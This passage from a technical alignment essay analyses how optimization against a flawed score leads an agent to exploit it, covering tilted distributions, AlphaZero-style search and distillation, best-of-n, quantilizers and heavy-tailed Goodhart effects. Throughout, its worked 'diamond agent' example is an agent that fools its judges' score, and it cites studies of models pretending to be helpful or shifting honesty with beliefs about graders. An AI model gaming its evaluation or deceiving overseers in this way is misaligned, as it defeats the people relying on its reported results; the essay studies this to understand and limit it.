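The scores have some meaning when the prior is known independently. Engineers who fine-tune a language model have the original model and can calculate its probabilities, so they don't have to invent a prior. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities then measures how training changed the probability of each answer.

That measurement covers only the change since the chosen starting point. In the diamond example, the original prior makes fooling the score 300 times less likely than synthesizing. If this reflects an aversion to deception that the agent learned earlier, the aversion belongs to the prior and doesn't appear in the scores at all. An engineer could measure from a still earlier version of the model. The implicit rewards from successive stages simply add up (at the same β), because

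```
log( q/p₀ ) = log( q/p₁ ) + log( p₁/p₀ )
```

where p₀ is the earliest model, p₁ an intermediate one and q the latest. The arithmetic doesn't show which stage gave the model its values.

Knowing the prior also doesn't show what the score measures. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a way to make a pre-trained model predict text under some condition. They note that training for helpfulness might produce a model that predicts a very helpful AI, or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful. Both models could earn the same reward in training. Likewise, a model rewarded for images that people find beautiful might learn about beauty or about its raters' tastes. We couldn't distinguish these cases even if we knew the prior and the score of every training output.

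Simplicity is a weaker guide, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give, but it can help once someone restricts what counts as a prior and a score. Suppose the prior must be a known language model and the score must depend only on the number of diamonds. Few policies over thousands of plans would fit this description, so a policy that fit it well would be strong evidence that the description is right. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on the restriction, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

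The best test of a split is whether it predicts what the agent does when something changes. For example, we can halve β, which weakens the penalty for departing from the prior, while keeping the assumed prior and scores the same.

| Assumed split | Fools the score at β = 1 | Fools the score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prior and scores | 44% | 99.8% |
| Uniform prior | 44% | 57% |
| Policy as prior, zero scores | 44% | 44% |
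| Accurate scores, generator biased towards fooling | 44% | 13% |

The four descriptions give the same policy at β = 1, but at β = 2 their predictions differ: the agent deceives its judges either almost always or about one time in eight. Observing the agent at both values of β would show which description is right. For example, we could calculate from the two policies that fooling scores 6 points more than synthesizing and is 300 times less likely under the prior.

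This calculation assumes that the formula holds. Some prior and scores will fit any two policies that give every plan some probability, so two temperatures determine the split without testing the formula. Testing it requires a third temperature. The prior and scores also have to stay the same as β changes, because if they could change freely, the formula would fit any new behavior.

### Values and beliefs learned together

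These tests are easiest to apply to a fine-tuned language model. They work less well for an agent that learned its values and its picture of the world at the same time, such as a person or a network trained from scratch with reinforcement learning.

Such an agent has no earlier version with the same beliefs but none of the values. A network's random starting weights do define a prior, but the score relative to that prior includes everything the network has learned, including where to find diamonds. Using this prior would confuse knowledge with values even more than treating all of a person's habits as values would.

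Simplicity doesn't separate them either. Suppose an agent treats a mine as worth 2 points. It may expect a 50% chance of a diamond that it values at 4 points, or an 80% chance of one that it values at 2.5. Neither description is noticeably simpler. We could offer the agent a bet on the mine's contents that pays in something other than diamonds, and its choice would help show what it predicts. But if its preferences bias its predictions, as in active inference, it might bet as though the chance were 80% when its evidence supports only 50%. To work out how much of its prediction comes from its preferences, we would need to know what an unbiased agent would conclude from the same evidence.

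Changing the environment remains the most promising test, but the result of Cao and colleagues applies only if the reward stays the same in both settings. Shard theory gives a reason to doubt that it does, since shards are active only in some contexts. If researchers found that no single score explained an agent's choices across settings, that would be evidence against describing the agent as a fixed grader combined with a prior. They could always keep the description by using a different score in every setting, but then they couldn't use it to predict the agent's choices in a new one.

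In an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a language model's honesty depended on what it believed about its grader. Changing such beliefs might help distinguish between splits. With a fixed prior and every score set to zero, the change would have made no difference. The result therefore favors a description in which the model's choices depend on what it believes will earn reward. It isn't decisive, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning, which could also have changed which actions the model was likely to consider.

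## The same distribution produced by learned habit or by search

Even when the prior and the scores are known, the formula gives only the probability of each plan and doesn't specify how an agent arrives at it. Very different programs could produce the diamond agent's distribution at β = 1, which is 20% mining, 33% synthesizing, 3% doing nothing and 44% gaming the score.

### Three programs for one policy

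The simplest program stores the four probabilities. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, mines if the number is below 0.201, synthesizes if it is between 0.201 and 0.529, and so on. A neural network trained to output the same probabilities could be sampled the same way, and neither uses a score to choose an action.

The second program uses rejection sampling. It draws a plan from the prior, looks up its score and accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − 8)/β), where 8 is the highest possible score. If it rejects the plan, it draws again. The chance of drawing a given plan and accepting it is the plan's prior probability times this exponential. The accepted plans therefore follow the tilted distribution, and the program never has to calculate Z.

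At β = 1, the program accepts the plan to fool the score every time it is drawn, the synthesizing plan about once in 400 times, and the mining plan about once in 1,100. It accepts about 0.23% of all draws, so it needs about 441 draws for each plan it carries out. At β = 2 it needs only 29. As β shrinks towards zero, the number approaches 1,000, because the program then accepts almost only the fooling plan.

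Rejection sampling also requires knowing the highest possible score. An engineer who believed that no plan could score above 2 would write a program that accepted synthesizing and fooling whenever they came up. It would fool the score 0.2% of the time instead of 44%. (Engineers more often use best-of-n sampling, which draws a fixed number of candidates and keeps the best, and which gives a somewhat different distribution.)

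The third program searches step by step. It looks ahead to find the soft values of making diamonds and staying in the office, uses them to choose between the two, and then chooses the rest of the plan. With four plans, it can examine every continuation. With many more, it would have to sample some or rely on a learned estimate. If it sampled five continuations from the office, it would miss the fooling plan 97.5% of the time, and would then have little reason to stay there.

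Suppose the engineers discover the error and correct the fooling plan's score from 8 to 0. The third program uses first-step values it learned before the correction.

| Program | Scores checked per decision, before the correction | Fools the score before | Fools the score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored probabilities | 0 | 44% | 44% |
| Rejection sampling | about 441 | 44% | 0.03% |
| Search with learned values | 2 | 44% | 0.2% |

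The stored probabilities don't change until someone retrains the program, whereas rejection sampling adjusts to the new score at once. The third program still stays in the office 47% of the time because its learned values reflect the old score, but when it stays there, it almost always does nothing.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes this difference as one between direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works out a good answer for each situation as it arises, for example by planning ahead. An amortized optimizer learns beforehand from many situations and their solutions, then maps a new situation straight to an answer. Training takes a lot of computation but each later answer takes little, so the average computation per answer, including training, becomes small over many uses.

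The program with stored probabilities is amortized. Rejection sampling and search are direct, since both use scores when the decision is made. Both may still have amortized parts, such as a learned prior or the learned values that kept the third program in the office. Millidge expects most capable systems to be hybrids of this kind and thinks people are too, acting from habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

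With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the answer it scores highest, while an amortized optimizer perfectly predicts the answers in its training data. A direct optimizer given more time can therefore do things it has never done before, but an amortized one should stay close to what it has learned. Millidge thinks amortized agents are probably much safer for this reason, although the argument assumes that dangerous behavior is rare in the training data.

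Millidge also thinks that shard theory mainly describes amortized agents, which repeat and generalize behavior that earned reward in training but don't look for reward when they act. This description fits value-child quite well, but it fits Turner's planning loop less well because the loop rates candidate plans when it makes a decision. That makes the loop a direct optimizer with a learned generator.

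An amortized agent also needn't have good values. The program with stored probabilities never calls a grader, yet it fools the judges 44% of the time because its probabilities came from a flawed score. A more accurate model of the same data would only reproduce the 44% more exactly. So Millidge's distinction isn't the same as Turner's. Evaluation-child, for example, could have learned to please his mother so thoroughly that he no longer has to think about her ratings.

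### AlphaZero

Researchers understand the combination of habit and search best in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training.

AlphaZero's neural network gives two outputs for each position. The policy assigns a probability to every legal move, and the value estimates how the game will end. The policy acts as a plan generator and the value as a grader. Before each move, AlphaZero runs a series of simulations known as Monte Carlo tree search. A simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, estimates the value of that position, and uses the estimate to update the averages for the moves that led there.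 At every position along the way, it picks the move with the highest

```
Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))
```

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far for move a, p(a) is its probability under the policy, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total number of simulations at that position, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. When the simulations end, AlphaZero normally plays the move that was tried most often.

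AlphaZero's designers found this rule by trial and intuition. Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a trade-off like the one behind the tilted distribution. The share of simulations that each move receives is close to the distribution q that maximizes

```
Σ q(a) Q(a) − λ KL(p‖q),     where λ = c√N / (k + N)
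```

and k is the number of legal moves. The divergence is the reversed one that GX-Chen and colleagues considered, so the exact solution resembles the prior times an exponentiated score but isn't quite the same thing.

The coefficient λ has the same role as β, and it falls as the search goes on. Running a hundred times as many simulations makes λ about ten times smaller, so AlphaZero relies less on learned habit and more on evaluation. In the diamond example, lowering λ from 2 to 0.2 raises the probability of exploiting the score from 71% to 97%.

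That calculation assumes that every plan's score is known from the start, but a real search learns a plan's score by trying it. Suppose we apply AlphaZero's rule to the four plans with c = 10 and treat untried plans as worth zero. For roughly the first 40,000 simulations, the search mostly tries synthesizing and never tries fooling the score. Then the second term for the fooling plan becomes large enough that the search tries it, finds a score of 8, and spends nearly all its later simulations on it. An engineer who tested this agent with 10,000 simulations per decision would see no sign of the problem.

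If a short search never tries a good move, the network can't learn from it. To address this, Grill and colleagues replaced the simulation counts with the exact solution. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, this helped a lot with five simulations per move and only slightly with fifty.

In chess, the value estimate may be wrong about a position in the middle of a game, but the rules decide the final result, so a deeper search can correct the estimate. In the diamond example, the final score itself is wrong. A deeper search makes the agent more likely to find the plan that fools its evaluation, but it cannot reveal that the plan makes no diamonds.

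### Turning evaluations into habits

AlphaZero trains its policy network to predict how the search divided its simulations between the moves in each position of its practice games. This is a form of distillation, and the next search starts from the updated policy. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which developed a similar method for the board game Hex, compares the search to a slow expert and the network to a fast apprentice that imitates the expert and then helps it by suggesting where to look. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that the search improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough.

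What began as an evaluation thus becomes a bias in which moves come to mind. Suppose the diamond agent copies its tilted policy into its generator and then applies the same scores again. The exponentials multiply:

```
p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · exp(r(x)/β) = p(x) · exp(2r(x)/β)
```

Two rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one round at β = 0.5, so the generator now proposes fooling the score 99.8% of the time. More generally, k rounds at β equal one round at β/k. A penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point in each round gives much less protection if the starting point moves after each round.

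Removing the grader afterwards would not undo this. After a single round, an agent that acts on the first plan it generates already exploits flaws in the score 44% of the time. This provides a specific mechanism for Turner's claim that training shapes the generator and the grader together. It also supports the view that some generator biases are old evaluations, although a distilled bias keeps the judgments without whatever would let the agent revise them.

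Blondel and colleagues likewise describe RL fine-tuning of language models as distilling the ideal distribution over whole texts into a model that writes one token at a time.

### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that gives some idea of how much a policy loses when it plays without the search that trained it. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The figures are Elo ratings, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points.

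| Program | Policy alone | Value of each possible move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The researchers also trained their own 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's ratings of about 15 billion moves, in positions taken from 10 million human games. The network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs, where Stockfish scored 2711.

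This became known as grandmaster-level chess without search, but the network still used a learned grader rather than pure habit. It predicted the value of every legal move and played the best one. In tests with smaller networks, one trained to predict Stockfish's chosen move solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, while one trained to rate moves solved 83.3%. Much of that difference arose because rating moves provides more training examples.

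Pure policies have since improved. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, distilled Leela's search into a network designed around the geometry of the chessboard. The network scored 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it rated every move, compared with 2299 for the older network on the same scale. Playing the most probable move took about a twentieth of the computation, but rating every move was still somewhat better. This agrees with the observation in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) that looking even one move ahead with a value network beats using a policy alone.

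A longer search makes a much larger difference. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a small network is rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. These ratings come from matches against versions of Stockfish and aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

Imitating a search isn't quite the right training for playing without one, for two reasons given in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026). How a search divides its simulations among moves is only a rough guide to which move is best for a player who can't search afterwards. The training games also came from a player that could search, so the network reaches different positions when it plays without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski trained a released Chessformer network further by having it play itself without search, which raised its accuracy on puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9% and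 left its playing strength about the same or slightly higher.

The additional puzzles it solved were near misses for the original network, which had ranked the right move second in 71% of its failures. The extra training recovered no puzzles where the original network gave the solution a probability below about 0.05. This kind of training can reinforce only moves the network tries, so a move it almost never tries is unlikely to become a habit, however good it is.

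A distilled policy can also favor different moves from the value output of the same network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's policy network favored the winning move but the final layer favored another, usually quieter move. If these positions had come up in training, the search would have put 93.1% of its simulations on the winning move. The network's own value output preferred the winning move in 97.0% of cases. When the researchers altered the network's activity so that it responded less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

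These puzzles were selected because the network failed on them, so the percentages don't measure how often it makes mistakes. But the cases are hard to reconcile with reading a policy's probabilities as its real evaluation. The policy and value outputs share most of one network, yet here they rank the moves differently. With enough search, the engine found the winning moves because the value estimates outweighed the policy's learned habit.

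### Planning by constraints

People often plan without listing whole plans and ranking them. When Ruth decides to cook for her friend, she may start from the facts that the friend doesn't eat meat, the shop closes at eight and her oven is broken. Each fact rules out many dinners before she has imagined any of them. It makes sense for her to begin with the tightest constraint and leave the drinks until later.

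The formula can describe the result if we give a score of zero to plans that meet a constraint and minus infinity to those that don't. The exponentials are then 1 and 0, so the tilted distribution is the prior restricted to the plans that qualify. If the diamond agent requires its plan to make at least one diamond, it mines 62.5% of the time and synthesizes 37.5%, whatever the value of β.

But choosing a plan one feature at a time is quite different from generating whole plans and grading them. Suppose a plan has ten features, and one in ten options for each feature satisfies its constraint. Rejection sampling on whole plans would take 10 billion draws on average. A planner that settled one feature at a time would need about ten draws for each, or a hundred in total. The difference is smaller if the constraints interact, because the planner may have to go back and change an earlier choice.

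The generator–grader picture therefore describes what this kind of planner chooses much better than how it chooses. No part of the planner has to compare finished plans. Of the three programs, it most resembles the step-by-step search, but it uses constraints instead of value estimates. Its planning counts as direct optimization because it applies the constraints when the problem arises, although it may have learned from experience which ones usually matter.

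Constraints can contain errors just as scores can. If the diamond agent requires only that the judges record at least one diamond, the fooling plan qualifies, but the agent would choose it only 0.12% of the time, because a recorded score of 8 counts no more than a score of 1. If the agent requires at least five recorded diamonds, only the fooling plan qualifies. A planner that accepts anything good enough is therefore less exposed to upward errors, but only while plans that don't fool the judges can meet its standard.

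### What a habit can't do

A purely amortized generator produces plans without scoring them. Anyone with the policy and a prior can calculate an implicit reward for each plan, but the generator doesn't use that number, so correcting it doesn't change which plans the generator produces.

More thinking time doesn't help such a generator either. It can draw a second plan, but that plan comes from the same distribution, and the generator has no way to choose between the two. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had a related weakness. When several moves seemed certain to win, it sometimes switched between different ways of winning, because it had no memory of which one it had been following. The researchers used Stockfish to help it finish such games.

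A learned policy also depends on the situations it met in training. The chess networks handle new positions well, and almost every game soon reaches positions they have not seen, but the rules are still the ones they trained on. If the rules changed, a search program given the new ones could at least compute their consequences, while a learned policy would go on proposing moves that suited the old ones.

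These weaknesses can also make an agent safer. An agent that can't improve a plan by thinking longer also can't find the blackboard scribbles that way, unless training has already made them likely. Two agents with identical probabilities today may therefore behave very differently if given a hundred times as long to think.

### Reasoning models

One could object that current language models don't fit this description of habit, because a reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Each token is still an amortized output of a learned network, but over the whole chain the model can propose a plan, find a fault in it and start again. Millidge's essay already treats chain-of-thought prompting as a very basic form of direct optimization. Sandmann and colleagues compare reasoning models with Leela. In their account, the model guides a search through possible chains of thought,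 and RL distills the successful chains back into the model.

Some researchers use "search" in a stricter sense. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes ordinary chain of thought as greedy and linear, because the model commits to a single line of reasoning and can't backtrack. In a tree search over thoughts, a separate procedure prompts the model for several possible next steps, evaluates them and returns to an earlier one if necessary. The description of chain of thought fits a model that never questions what it has written, but a model can also write that its last step was wrong and try another, which has much the same effect as returning to an earlier branch.

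There is evidence that models learn to do something like this without a program that makes them do it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied a model that reasons in its internal activity instead of in words, and decoded which answer to a multiple-choice question it favored at each step. The model first spread its probability over several answers, then shifted towards one, and then either settled on it or switched to another. It backtracked on 32% of questions, usually towards the correct answer, and its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with implausible ones, the model explored for 54% less time.

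A single pass through a network may involve some planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that Leela's policy network represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) traced this as far as seven moves ahead in some positions. These results don't contradict Millidge's earlier view that a fixed number of layers would make powerful search inside one pass difficult, since looking seven moves ahead along a few lines is far less search than running 100,000 simulations.

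The reply seems right about thinking time, which lets a reasoning model consider more plans and so find some that its first impulse would almost never produce. It is less clear that the model gains an independent score, because its criticisms of a plan come from the same network that proposed the plan and may share the same blind spots. (Whether models judge plans better than they generate them is a separate question.) An outside evaluator brings back the older difficulty. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), searches guided by a verifier can fail because the verifier's errors compound.

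Reasoning also complicates the idea of a generator's bias. Suppose the diamond agent writes down all four plans, rejects three and carries out the fourth. The formula still applies to the final choice, but the probability that the agent fools the score now depends on how often it comes up with a plan to do so while reasoning and how often it then rejects that plan. Training on the outcome can change either rate.

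## Whether the prior keeps out plans that fool the score

Turner expects a diamond-valuing agent to avoid fooling itself partly because it will seldom think of plans that would fool it. In the formula, this means the prior gives such plans very little probability. Whether that is enough protection depends on how large the errors in the score are and how hard the agent optimizes.

### How unlikely the plan has to be

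With a prior probability of one in a thousand, the fooling plan becomes more likely than synthesizing once β falls below 1.05. If better values had lowered that prior probability to one in a million, the agent would choose the fooling plan 0.08% of the time at β = 1, instead of 44%.

A larger error would cancel this improvement. If the fooling plan scored 14.9 instead of 8, the agent would again choose it 44% of the time. In general, dividing a plan's prior probability by 1,000 offsets 6.9β extra points of error. A smaller β also cancels the improvement, as these chances of choosing the fooling plan show.

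| Prior probability of fooling the score | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 44% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.08% | 30% | over 99.99% |
| One in a billion | 0.00008% | 0.04% | 98.8% |

The relevant probability is the total for all plans that exploit the score, so it isn't enough for each one to be very unlikely. If there are a thousand ways to confuse the judges, each with a prior probability of one in a million and a score of 8, the agent is no safer than it was with a single such plan at one in a thousand.

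At low β, the agent also fools the score less often if its aversion to fooling is in the score rather than the prior, which is not what one might expect from Turner's argument. If we move the original prior's whole bias into the score, the agent at β = 0.5 fools the score 57% of the time instead of 99.8%. Halving β doubles the influence of everything in the score, including the aversion, but leaves the prior unchanged. An aversion that exists only in the prior therefore has less influence relative to the score as the agent optimizes harder.

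Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study what happens when optimization increases without limit, using the tilted distribution as one of their models, with optimizing power k equal to 1/β. They imagine researchers who can check that an AI's values match human values in all but a small fraction of possible states of the world. If people regard no state as perfect, one wrongly valued state is enough for disaster, because the AI may give its highest value to the state that people consider worst. Any prior that gives every state nonzero probability leads to the same result in the limit.

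In their example, an AI controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last setting makes two trains crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Starting from a uniform prior, it causes the crash 70% of the time at k = 10. If the prior probability of the crash is one in a million and the other settings are equally likely, the crash becomes more likely than the best setting only when k exceeds about 127. The low prior therefore protects against the crash up to a much higher k, but doesn't rule it out. The theorem is about which faulty values could pass the researchers' check, not how likely training is to produce them.

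*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result for a fixed objective in a complex environment. Under its conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, very capable pursuit of the objective is catastrophic, and an AI with suitably limited capabilities achieves valuable outcomes. The diamond agent follows this pattern. Its average true worth rises from 1.10 under the prior to a peak of about 1.30 near β = 1.75, then falls to 0.86 at β = 1 and almost to zero at β = 0.5.

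### Drawing many plans and keeping the best

Best-of-n sampling draws n plans from the generator and keeps the highest-scoring one, so n is a more concrete measure of how hard an agent searches. The generator stays the same as n grows. Each draw therefore has a 0.001 chance of being the fooling plan, and the chance that the fooling plan is among the n draws is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Plans drawn | Fools the score | Average score | Average true worth | KL divergence from the prior | log n − (n−1)/n |
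|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.03 | 1.95 | 1.06 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.57 | 1.81 | 1.43 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.79 | 0.74 | 4.15 | 5.91 |

The average score rises throughout, but the true worth peaks at 1.97 with 15 draws, and an engineer who saw only the score would have no reason to stop there.

The last column is a formula that researchers often use for the divergence between best-of-n and the original model. To derive it, suppose that no two outputs have the same score and that each output is so improbable that it will hardly ever appear twice among the n draws. Let u be the fraction of the generator's probability that lies on outputs scoring below a given draw. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

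```
∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log( n uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = log n + (n−1) ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log u du
                          = log n − (n−1)/n
```

because the last integral, from 0 to 1, equals −1/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can't move it further than log 2, or 0.69, but the formula keeps growing without limit as n increases. They show that the formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is much less than 1. Long answers from a language model often meet this condition, but the diamond agent doesn't meet it because it proposes mining half the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the upper bound to other kinds of generative model and gives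 a bound of n − 1 − log n for the reversed divergence.

Best-of-n has a safety limit that the tilted distribution lacks. It can make any plan at most n times as likely as the generator does, because the plan has only n chances to be drawn. Once a plan has the highest score, a larger error in that score doesn't make it more likely to be chosen. With ten draws, a fooling plan that scored 8 million would still be chosen only 1% of the time, whereas the tilted distribution would choose it almost always at any practical β.

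Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-n output scores higher than one from the original model at most n/(n+1) of the time. That limit is 91% with ten draws and 99.9% with a thousand. In the diamond example, going from ten draws to a thousand makes the agent about 63 times as likely to fool the score. So when rare errors are the main worry, a modest search gets most of the benefit with a small fraction of the risk. This would be less true if a few very rare plans were also far better than the rest.

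### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent built around such a limit. A q-quantilizer sorts the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the prior's probability, and draws a plan from that fraction in proportion to the prior. A 0.1-quantilizer for diamonds keeps the fooling plan, which has probability 0.001, and fills the remaining 0.099 with synthesizing. It synthesizes 99% of the time and fools the score 1% of the time, for an average true worth of 1.98. A 0.001-quantilizer keeps only the fooling plan, so it always fools the score.

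Suppose each plan has a hidden cost c(x) of zero or more that the score leaves out. Since a q-quantilizer gives no plan more than 1/q times its prior probability,

```
Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ Σ ( p(x)/q ) c(x) = (1/q) Σ p(x) c(x)
```

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, puts this in words: choosing at random from the top 10% of actions has at most ten times the expected cost of acting on the original distribution. In the diamond example, the hidden cost is the 8 points by which the score overrates the fooling plan. Its average is 0.008 under the prior and 0.08 for the 0.1-quantilizer, which is exactly the bound.

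The proof requires only a prior under which the average harm from bad plans is small, so nobody has to know which plans are bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. Someone who instead always chose the best apple by a faulty standard might pick the rotten one every time.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best agents of this kind. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the argument. If an agent makes some plan 441 times as likely as the prior does, then in the worst case all the hidden harm comes from that plan, and the agent's expected harm is 441 times the prior's. A quantilizer with q = 1/441 has the same worst case and the highest average score possible under that limit. The tilted distribution at β = 1 makes the fooling plan 441 times as likely as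 the prior does. This quantilizer also fools the score 44% of the time, but it synthesizes the rest of the time, so its true worth averages 1.12, compared with 0.86 for the tilted distribution.

The guarantee fails if the score can leave out large benefits as well as costs. Suppose mining keeps a nearby town's water clean, but the score omits this benefit. The original agent mines half the time, but the 0.1-quantilizer never does, so the town loses its clean water. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the prior has any guarantee. Carey argues in *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, that this is the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, whose side effects could be enormous.

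Quantilizing also requires a good prior. If the agent has already distilled its tilted policy into its generator, 44% of the plans the generator proposes fool the score, and a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only such plans. MIRI points out that repeated decisions are also a problem. An agent that quantilizes ten steps in a row with q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the prior.

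Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the agents received a misleading score. In Video Pinball, for example, an agent can earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely, which the designer is assumed not to want. Agents trained by reinforcement learning earned high scores in all three games but played badly by the true standard. Quantilizers trained on the top-scoring human demonstrations did better in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in a game about making a one-legged robot hop. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including Video Pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. A guarantee against large hidden costs doesn't imply better results than imitation, and a network trained on a few hundred games only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem.

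### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty doesn't limit how much more likely a plan can become. It charges for the average logarithm of the change, so a policy can make a plan vastly more likely at little cost if it still chooses the plan only occasionally. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this makes the penalty useless. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.)

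They write the score as the true worth plus an error, and ask how often very large scores occur under the original policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(at) · P(score > t) grows without limit for every positive a. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, but normal distributions are not.

Their theorem says that if the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive ε, however small, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence below ε. To construct it, they raise the chance of a score above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The divergence is at most about

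```
(c/t) · log( 1 / P(score > t) )
```

With heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose the original policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. A new policy that raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gains about 15 points on average, with a divergence of 0.15. If it instead raised the chance of scoring above 1,000,000 from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, it would gain the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003, and it would behave like the original 99,999 times out of 100,000.

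If true worth has light tails, its average can't change much when the divergence is tiny. So the average score can go to infinity while true worth stays no better on average than under the original policy. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite at every β, so the formula doesn't define a tilted distribution.

Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase the score and the divergence together, possibly with some gain in true worth, than to find these policies. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, a method engineers sometimes use. They argue that once the average score is very large, a policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

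Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If the error and the true worth are independent under the prior, the exponential of their sum splits into two factors:

```
exp( (worth + error)/β ) = exp( worth/β ) · exp( error/β )
```

The score then tilts worth and error separately, and the agent ends up with as much true worth as a perfect score would have given it. Kwa and colleagues prove that average worth then grows without limit as β approaches zero, if worth has no upper limit. (The tails must also be light enough for Z to stay finite.)

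This requires the error to be independent of worth, and an error that merely averages zero isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which worth follows a standard normal distribution and the score is exact except for mediocre outputs, those with a worth between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error that averages zero. Among outputs with extremely high scores, the average worth is zero, because a mediocre output with a large positive error is much more common than an excellent output. The diamond example also violates independence, since the error occurs on a plan that is worth nothing.

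To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score very highly. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The chat model was so unlikely to write this string that using it even occasionally would add far more divergence than reward.

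This is some of the most direct evidence that a prior can keep out plans that fool the score. But it covers only the flaws that one search method found in one model, and the search could try only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The exploit was also gibberish, which a fluent model almost never writes. The prior would give much less protection against an agent that deceives its judges in good English.

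Capping the score would remove its heavy tail, but the cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading AI that, with a capped reward, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Measurements of over-optimization

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how true quality changes as language models are optimized against a flawed reward, using an approach that later studies followed. They treated a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones to imitate it and optimized against the smaller ones. Quality by the true standard first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then leveled off or fell.

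Kwa and colleagues noticed that this decline conflicts with the harmless case, since the reward models they tested had light tails. They suspect that errors and quality aren't independent in real models, because text that exploits a reward model tends to have features people dislike. The OpenAI reward models used in the 2023 experiments might also have had heavier tails than the public ones.

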